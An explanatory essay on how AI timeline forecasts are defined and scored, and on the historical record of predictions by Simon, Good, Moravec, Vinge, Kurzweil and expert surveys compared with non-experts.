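# The track record of AI timeline forecasts, and whether predicting advanced AI requires understanding intelligence

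## What does an AI timeline forecast say, and how is it scored?

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. It can be a single date, a range of dates or a set of probabilities spread over future years. People have been making such forecasts for about seventy years, mostly about machines that can match humans at intellectual work, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The newest forecasts give dates only a few years away. In October 2026, Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI in 2028 or 2029. Ten months earlier, he had thought it might be five to ten years away.

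Some sceptics point to past forecasts that missed and ask why new ones deserve more trust. Others object that nobody has a theory of intelligence, meaning an explanation of what intelligence is and how it works that is good enough to predict what a given system will be able to do. Without one, they argue, there is no basis for saying that advanced AI will arrive soon. Judging either objection requires knowing which event a forecast is about, what its date means, and what would make it wrong.

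### Different dates, different events

The event is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary a good deal. Hassabis means a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a wording that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises for leaving out physical tasks. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", one of the rival definitions listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

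Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead compare an AI system with a well-educated adult. They adapt psychologists' tests of people to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and count 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. They warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A system might do a large share of paid work while still failing the memory tests, and forecasters using these two definitions would then disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

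Surveys of AI researchers mostly avoid the word AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as machines that can do every task without human help, and do it better than people and at lower cost. This is a much higher bar than Hassabis's because it includes physical work and cost. They also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Although the two events sound nearly identical, the survey's 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

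HLMI has meant different things in different surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) defined it as a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used it for machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A chart that combines HLMI dates from several surveys therefore mixes forecasts of different achievements. Some are for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, and others are for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

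In 2016 Muehlhauser, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined HLMI as a machine that can match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. He then varied the definition to suit different concerns. Someone worried about jobs might ask about 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask when a machine will match a worker at the 90th percentile at any price. One person could reasonably give quite different dates for these three definitions. Muehlhauser found that published forecasts rarely specified their target this closely. He also noted that a machine reaching human level at the last occupation on such a list would probably be far beyond it at most of the others.

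It also takes time for companies to use a capability that exists in a laboratory, and more time for the economy to visibly change. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be correct.

### Medians and modes

Suppose two forecasters do mean the same event. Their dates may still be different kinds of number. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2027:

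| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives in that year | 18% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 41% |
| Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year | 18% | 32% | 43% | 52% | 59% | |

The modal date, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median date, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is in 2030. The median is later because there are many later possibilities, even though each has a small probability. Some sites instead show the expected (average) year, as Manifold does for its prediction-market question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A few very late possibilities can move this average well past the median.

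If 2027 passes without AGI, that does not refute the forecaster, who thought that outcome 82% likely. The forecast still changes, because the remaining probabilities have to add up to 100% again. Each one grows by a factor of 1/0.82, and the median (the 50% point) moves to the end of 2031. This is more than a year later than before, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2027.

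Several newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, kept 2027 as its date because that was the lead author's modal year, although his median had already moved to 2028, as a co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group later published new estimates, the newspapers compared the old mode with a new median or a similar figure and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project objects to this mistake at some length in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

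### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance has not made an error if it doesn't happen, so judging forecasters requires looking at many of their forecasts together. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen.

Calibration alone is a low hurdle. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For N yes-or-no questions it is

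Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here are three made-up questions:

| Question | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system beat the record on a certain test this year? | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will a certain company release its next model by June? | 0.7 | No (0) | 0.49 |
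| Will a certain AI bill become law this year? | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so their average over the three questions is 0.18. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who leaned the same way on each question but said 100%, 100% and 0% would have scored 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². That expression is smallest when p equals q, so stating a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse.

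A timeline forecast can be scored this way once it has a deadline. On the question "AGI by the end of 2027?", the forecaster in the earlier table says 18% and a doubter says 2%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, they score 0.03 and 0.0004, which are nearly the same. If it has, they score 0.67 and 0.96. Years without AGI are therefore weak evidence about which forecaster is better, and the record so far contains only such years.

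### Why most timeline forecasts have no score yet

Experts disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so nobody can record an outcome for forecasts of when it will. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or test, and that no test is generally accepted. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser found researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had already argued in 2023, with Peter Norvig, that language models were AGI. Joscha Bach, who has worked on the idea of AGI since its early days, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

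One remedy is to write the test down in advance. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, does this. Among other things, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a human. In July 2026 the Metaculus community's median for that question was November 2030, while its median for a separately defined "weakly general" system was September 2027. Both questions were still open then, and the stricter one can stay open until 1 January 2200, so someone who forecasts 2120 may not live to see the forecast scored.

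This lopsidedness distorts any tally of past forecasts. Until people agree that AGI has arrived, every deadline that passes resolves to "no", so only the forecasts with the earliest dates can have failed. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035, and forecasters in 1990 had spread their dates evenly on either side of 2035. Someone checking in 2026 would find that every date that had passed was too early, and might conclude that forecasters are consistently too optimistic. They could not yet count a forecast of 2150 as wrong, even if it was made for bad reasons.

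### What forecasters can score instead

Counting forecasts whose dates have passed is still useful, as long as one remembers which forecasts this leaves out. Most old predictions gave a date but no probability, so they can't be given a Brier score, and the best one can do is record a miss.

Nearer milestones provide more evidence about a forecast's accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. This tests the early part of the scenario but provides much less evidence about the later part, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up.

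Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, give the clearest forecasting questions because the answer is a number on a known date, but that number is hard to interpret. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Sarma and colleagues warn that test questions leak into training data and that developers tune their systems to popular benchmarks. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly and be wrong about what it means for AGI. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that good calibration on short, well-specified questions carries over to long, vague ones.

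Finally, some forecasters derive their dates from a model whose parts other people can check. The inputs typically include compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a robust signal and specific arrival dates as a weak one. The dates are weaker because someone could project the growth of compute perfectly without knowing how much of it AGI requires.

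Intermediate outputs can also be checked. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress at the company Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They based this on estimates by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Treated as a yes-or-no question, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible, though the score is uncertain because the outcome is itself an estimate. They had expected too little speed-up, and moved their dates earlier as a result.

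### Three claims about understanding intelligence

Critics who think AI forecasting lacks a foundation usually argue that we do not understand intelligence, so predictions about AGI are empty. The scoring described above does not answer this argument, which contains three separate claims.

The building claim is that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. If that is right, improving today's systems by trial and error will not produce AGI, so a forecast of AGI has to allow time for someone to find a theory of intelligence.

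According to the dating claim, predicting when AGI will arrive requires a theory of intelligence, even if engineers can build AGI without one. On this view, published dates are as likely to be too late as too early.

The behaviour claim is that without a theory of intelligence, nobody can predict what an advanced AI would do once it exists, including whether AI systems would take lasting control of human affairs against people's will.

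A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Someone who thinks that trial and error will produce AGI rejects the building claim, but may find the dating claim more convincing for that reason, since it is hard to predict when trial and error will succeed. Someone else may trust trend lines to give a rough date and still think the machine's behaviour is unpredictable. If a laboratory built AGI tomorrow without a theory, that would refute the building claim but would not be evidence for or against the behaviour claim.

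## What did forecasters expect before 2010, and what happened?

AI became a research field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders expected machines with human abilities within a few decades. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions, thinks people exaggerate this one. Simon also wrote that humans would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face. But his claim about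 what machines would be able to do was clear, and it had not come true by 1980.

In 1962, the mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good guessed that a machine clever enough to design better machines, and so cause very rapid scientific progress, would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate back 16 years, to 1994, give or take ten years. The most famous date of the period may be a journalist's invention. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser also distrusts the article because it gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claims that Shakey, a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor, could roam the Moon for months. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects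 failed forecasts, still includes the quotation. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", a much longer forecast that was also wrong.

The earliest known survey of experts was more mixed than these quotations. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second group's in 2022, so more than half of the respondents were too early. The largest group chose the most distant answer, and their forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

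### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

Disappointment set in during the 1970s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, reduced its AI funding in about 1973. After a critical report by James Lighthill, the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Researchers later called such a period of falling funding and interest an "AI winter". Muehlhauser concludes that by then most researchers had learned how hard human-level AI would be, and few still discussed it as something that might arrive within the next couple of decades.

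When funding returned in the early 1980s, it went to expert systems, much narrower programs that each imitate a specialist's decisions on one kind of task. Their builders interview specialists and write down what they know as if-then rules. Given the facts of a case, the program finds rules whose conditions match, adds their conclusions to the facts and repeats this until it reaches an answer. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders for computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems by 1988, which together saved an estimated $10 million a year.

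Expert systems were useless outside their rules. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Cyc, a project at a research consortium in Texas that was planned to take ten years, aimed to fill this gap with a database of common sense. Its builders estimated they would need more than 100 million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions. Cyc moved to its own company in the mid-1990s and continued for decades without producing a machine with general common sense. The AI systems that now answer everyday questions learned from enormous amounts of text instead.

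In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with the consortium that later housed Cyc, and Britain restored the funding it had cut. Because Japan's plan had an end date, it was the closest thing the decade had to an official forecast of intelligent machines, and it failed. According to Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, the project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

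Some researchers had worried about this in advance. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held at the field's main American conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened with a worst case for 1989, which he said some people were calling the "AI Winter". In it, the Pentagon's autonomous vehicle programme collapses, the Fifth Generation project makes no progress, every start-up fails and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He did not think this was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

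A milder version of what McDermott described happened when he said it might, though he had underestimated how likely it was. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987. In 1988 the Pentagon's programme cancelled new spending on AI.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic on the panel and more accurate. He had met a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that these programs already contained everything a person knows. Schank expected large companies to set up AI groups staffed by people with little training in AI, get poor results and then complain to senior officials in Washington. He also said that ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He had done none of it, and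 now thought that even fifty years might not be enough.

Critics often count this boom and bust as a second failed prediction of human-level AI. Muehlhauser looked for such predictions and found very few. One collection of published forecasts contained only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two from Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Press coverage is consistent with Muehlhauser's finding. A 1984 article in *Fortune* reported Minsky and Schank as saying that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques made practical by cheaper computers, and that real advances would need new breakthroughs.

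The collection is far from complete. Its compilers probably found the forecasts that were easiest to find, and Muehlhauser came across several that it lacks. Still, a large wave of near-term forecasts from the 1980s would have been hard to miss. The bust is good evidence that investors overrate new products, but weak evidence about how well experts can predict when human-level AI will arrive, because hardly any of them tried.

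### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec based his forecasts on a method that other people could check and that later forecasters borrowed. He estimated how much computing a human brain does, then asked when that much computing would become affordable. His adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed, because he thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked the necessary theory.

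For the first step he used the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement, and engineers had written computer programs that do the same job, so he could compare the two directly. He set out the arithmetic most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). A human retina makes about a million detections at a time and repeats them about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each one:

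100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second. In the 1998 paper he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he got 100 trillion operations a second.

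Both figures are based on two assumptions. The first, which nobody had shown to be true, is that the rest of the brain does about as much computing as the retina for its size or number of cells. The second is that an efficient program can imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together without simulating each neuron. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue's special chips gave it the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about one thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so he could have made almost any result fit.

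The second step was to project the price of computing. Moravec found that for most of the century, machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, computing power that costs $10 million in 2010 costs $10,000 in 2030. Such rapid improvement limits how much errors in the first step affect the forecast. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as he thought, the date moves by less than seven years.

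In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimates had changed over thirty years. The table draws on that account and *Mind Children*, and includes the hardware that followed.

| Date of estimate | Operations a second needed | Machine | Forecast date for the hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s, with an effort like the Apollo programme | Nobody paid for it |
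| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | Supercomputer | Late 1990s, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Supercomputers reached this speed by 1998, but did other work |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | A $6 million machine passed it by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Computer costing $10,000 | About 2020 or 2030 | Reached by 2019 at slightly over $10,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 | Not yet due |

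The first forecast depended on funding that never came, and the shortage lasted much longer than Moravec expected. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he showed that the computers available to most AI researchers ran at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. Computer prices fell steeply over those thirty years, but research budgets for computers fell just as fast. Researchers who had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s were working on $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the price of computing correctly and still been badly wrong about how much computing power AI researchers would have.

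### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Later writers disagree about whether Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists him as expecting computers with humanlike abilities by about that year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who criticizes using hardware to predict when AI will arrive, reads him similarly.

The passage in *Mind Children* is more limited. Moravec wrote that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second. If hardware kept improving at the same rate, he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. Readers understandably turned this hardware forecast into a date for the humanlike computer itself. His 2004 account does not mention 2010 and gives the book's prediction as enough computing in a $10,000 machine by "about 2020 or 2030".

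Moravec's dates for the hardware were 2010 for an expensive supercomputer and 2020 to 2030 for affordable machines. His dates for machines that think were later. *Mind Children* has a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, although readers still argue over whether he meant the machine's intelligence or only its computing power. He also expected machines to surpass people in every important way by 2038. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected robots with most human abilities, including reasoning, between 2030 and 2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in 1999, he expected robots to start to rival human intelligence by 2050. None of his deadlines for human-level intelligence has passed.

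The hardware forecasts were good. In the late 1990s, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* noted that the American government was paying $94 million for a computer that could do 3 trillion operations a second. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 to do over 10 trillion for about $6 million, about six years before his deadline. An affordable computer with similar power also came early in his predicted range. A 2019 blog post, *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019*, put a top-specification iMac Pro costing more than $10,000 at 11 trillion operations a second. By then, graphics cards with similar ratings sold for less than $1,000.

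Moravec was less accurate about what people would do with this computing power. In 1991 he expected the first decade of this century to bring "universal robots" that could clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tune up cars. The household robots people bought in those years were vacuum cleaners. He also expected robots to master seeing and moving first and to combine these with humanlike reasoning only in the 2030s. Instead, computers were writing essays and solving university mathematics problems while robots still struggled with housework.

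Moravec's method also left open which computer matters. He claimed that AI improves as researchers get faster machines. In an exchange published with his 1998 paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this meant the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available to anyone (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If it meant the typical one, Hanson observed, a funder could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

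The forecast changes by well over a decade depending on which machine it refers to, since the $10 million machine arrived so much earlier than the affordable one. Moravec preferred the later date because he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies have since spent far more than that to train a single model. He had not considered that one expensive training run can produce a system that millions of people use.

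### Vinge's range

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the best-known forecast of the 1990s at a NASA symposium in March 1993. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes its opening: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He added that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because he thought the world after it would be impossible to predict.

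Vinge also gave a range. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he acknowledged a jibe by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid ambiguity he wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event did not occur before 2005, and the later limit does not pass until the end of 2030. A critic could still count his thirty-year forecast as a miss, since it ran out in 2023. He gave no probabilities for the range, so it is unclear how wrong he would be if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2031.

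The event he described is also hard to compare with AGI. It requires greater-than-human intelligence, which AGI does not, but he allowed routes to it besides AI, including large computer networks, biological improvements to the brain, and computers so closely connected to their users that the pair counts as superhuman. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

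Vinge based his range largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he used Moravec's estimate of how much was needed. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines agreed with Moravec that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. That range, 2002 to 2032, is close to Vinge's own. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be too slow by a factor of ten billion. If hardware improved a thousandfold every twenty years, closing that gap would take about 67 years, until 2059. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought it would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

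Vinge described what would happen if his forecast failed, which few forecasters of the time did. If the minority was right, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Progress did not level off. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) observed that supercomputers had passed a thousand trillion operations a second and that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's track, and he kept his forecast range unchanged.

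This shared reasoning makes the agreement among forecasters of the period weaker evidence than it seems. A large error in Moravec's estimate of the brain would have affected every forecast that relied on it. Muehlhauser assigns 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection he studied to a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s and talked on the same mailing lists.

### Kurzweil's dated predictions

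Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, reasoned in the same way but gave many more dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted human-level AI by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he set the date for the Singularity at 2045, by which time he expected people to have merged with vastly more powerful machines. The 1999 book also described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, using present-tense sentences such as "Computers are now largely invisible." Both years have passed, so others have been able to grade these descriptions.

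Armstrong organised the first large grading of Kurzweil's predictions (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. He gave each volunteer the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have rated the same ones. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine returned ratings. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the predictions separately. For the 2019 predictions he used 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

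| Predictions and graders | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil rated his own accuracy much higher. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he reviewed his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 as correct.

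Part of the difference comes from how the graders divided the text. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appeared as two predictions on Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second, which was hardly a prediction, true. Splitting sentences this way can raise a score by adding easy statements, or lower it when one mistake makes several connected statements false. The volunteers also had to decide how common something must be before it counts as "in use". These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they can't fully explain the gap between 42% and 86%.

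It is harder to say whether 42% is good. Many of the statements were quite specific, and random guessing would have done far worse. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. The results for 2019 were clearly worse, with 52% of the ratings plain "false". Five statements, mostly about virtual reality, were rejected outright by everyone who graded them. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images of the other person. One of the best-rated predictions was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

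These statements test Kurzweil's judgement about technology in general, since none of them is a forecast of human-level AI. His hardware prediction for 2019 is more relevant to the 2029 date. He put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, and expected a device costing about $6,000 at 2019 prices to match it by that year. The iMac Pro that met Moravec's forecast was about 1,800 times too slow to meet Kurzweil's, and it cost more. The two men had extrapolated similar price curves but disagreed about the brain's computing power, and that gap would take about eleven years to close if the computing power available at a given price doubled every year.

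Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date for 27 years. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, repeats both 2029 and 2045 (Mediafax, *„Profetul” singularității*). According to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), many experts thought 2029 too optimistic when he first gave it. In 2026 it is an ordinary forecast, within about a year of Hassabis's dates and the Metaculus community's median. The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book when it came out, is unpersuaded. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he still puts superhuman AI twenty years away.

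Other forecasters have moved their predictions towards 2029, which is some evidence in Kurzweil's favour, since they have seen what AI systems can now do and he had not. It is weaker evidence for his method, because he expected brain-equivalent computing to be cheap by 2019, ten years before human-level AI, and by his own estimate of how much computing the brain does, it was not. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, either the brain needs less computing than he thought, or AI can reach human level with less computing than a brain uses.

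## Is AI always twenty years away, and do experts predict it better?

Kurzweil has stuck to one date, but a common complaint is that other AI forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away. I. J. Good's forecasts fit this pattern well. Muehlhauser found that in 1959 Good guessed a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. Good's two later forecasts gave dates 16 and 24 years ahead.

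Another complaint is that experts predict the arrival of AI no better than anyone else. Much of the evidence for both complaints comes from one small collection of forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

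To compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the 50% date if a forecaster gave one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He counted a survey as one forecast, at the median expert's date. When someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unadjusted, because the collection had few of either and about equal numbers of each.

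The midpoint rule can give odd results. In 1977 John McCarthy thought AI would take "five to 500 years", which the rule would turn into 252 years. The rule may also have pushed some forecasts towards twenty years. Armstrong had to decide case by case whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range or a deadline. If he read "within forty years" as a range, the rule would turn it into twenty.

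Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people most often predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. They counted 34 of the 95 forecasts as 16 to 25 years ahead. Experts and non-experts seemed to forecast alike, with 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) in that range. The 15 forecasts that had already failed also looked much like the whole set, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes.

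### Who counted as an expert

AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had a column for how each person had reached their forecast, but none for whether they were an expert. Entries in the method column included "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label apparently covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. This label was on 62 forecasts and missing from 33, exactly matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Someone had evidently used the label to count experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

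The paper had therefore compared two mixed groups. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could count as a non-expert, as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel did, although both work on AGI. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others were in both groups because the collection included several forecasts from each, not all made by the same method. These repeats were only a little over 10% of the data, so they were a small part of the problem.

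AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by their work into four groups: researchers who aim directly at AGI, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Armstrong used an edited version of the data to calculate how far ahead each group's forecasts placed AI. The last column, from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, covers only forecasts made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
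|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and people outside these fields mostly expected a much longer wait. But the samples are tiny, and the "others" made fewer than ten forecasts, so their 13% is a single forecast. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, so the AGI researchers may have expected it soon before they had any expertise.

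In a larger comparison, experts instead gave later dates than non-experts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news site The Conversation when a computer would match a typical human at most professions. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. The readers' date for a 90% chance, 2060, was earlier than the AI researchers' date for a 50% chance.

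Outsiders were therefore the most pessimistic group in MIRI's collection and the most optimistic in Walsh's survey. Much of this difference is probably due to how each study found its outsiders. Walsh's outsiders had just read an article about a program beating top poker players, while those in MIRI's collection had chosen to make a public statement about AI, perhaps to argue against the optimists.

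Neither study can show who is more accurate, because none of these dates has arrived. AI researchers have since moved towards the readers' date. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had a median of 2047 for HLMI, which it defined much more strictly than Walsh did. The readers' answer now looks less naive than it did in 2017, but it could still be wrong.

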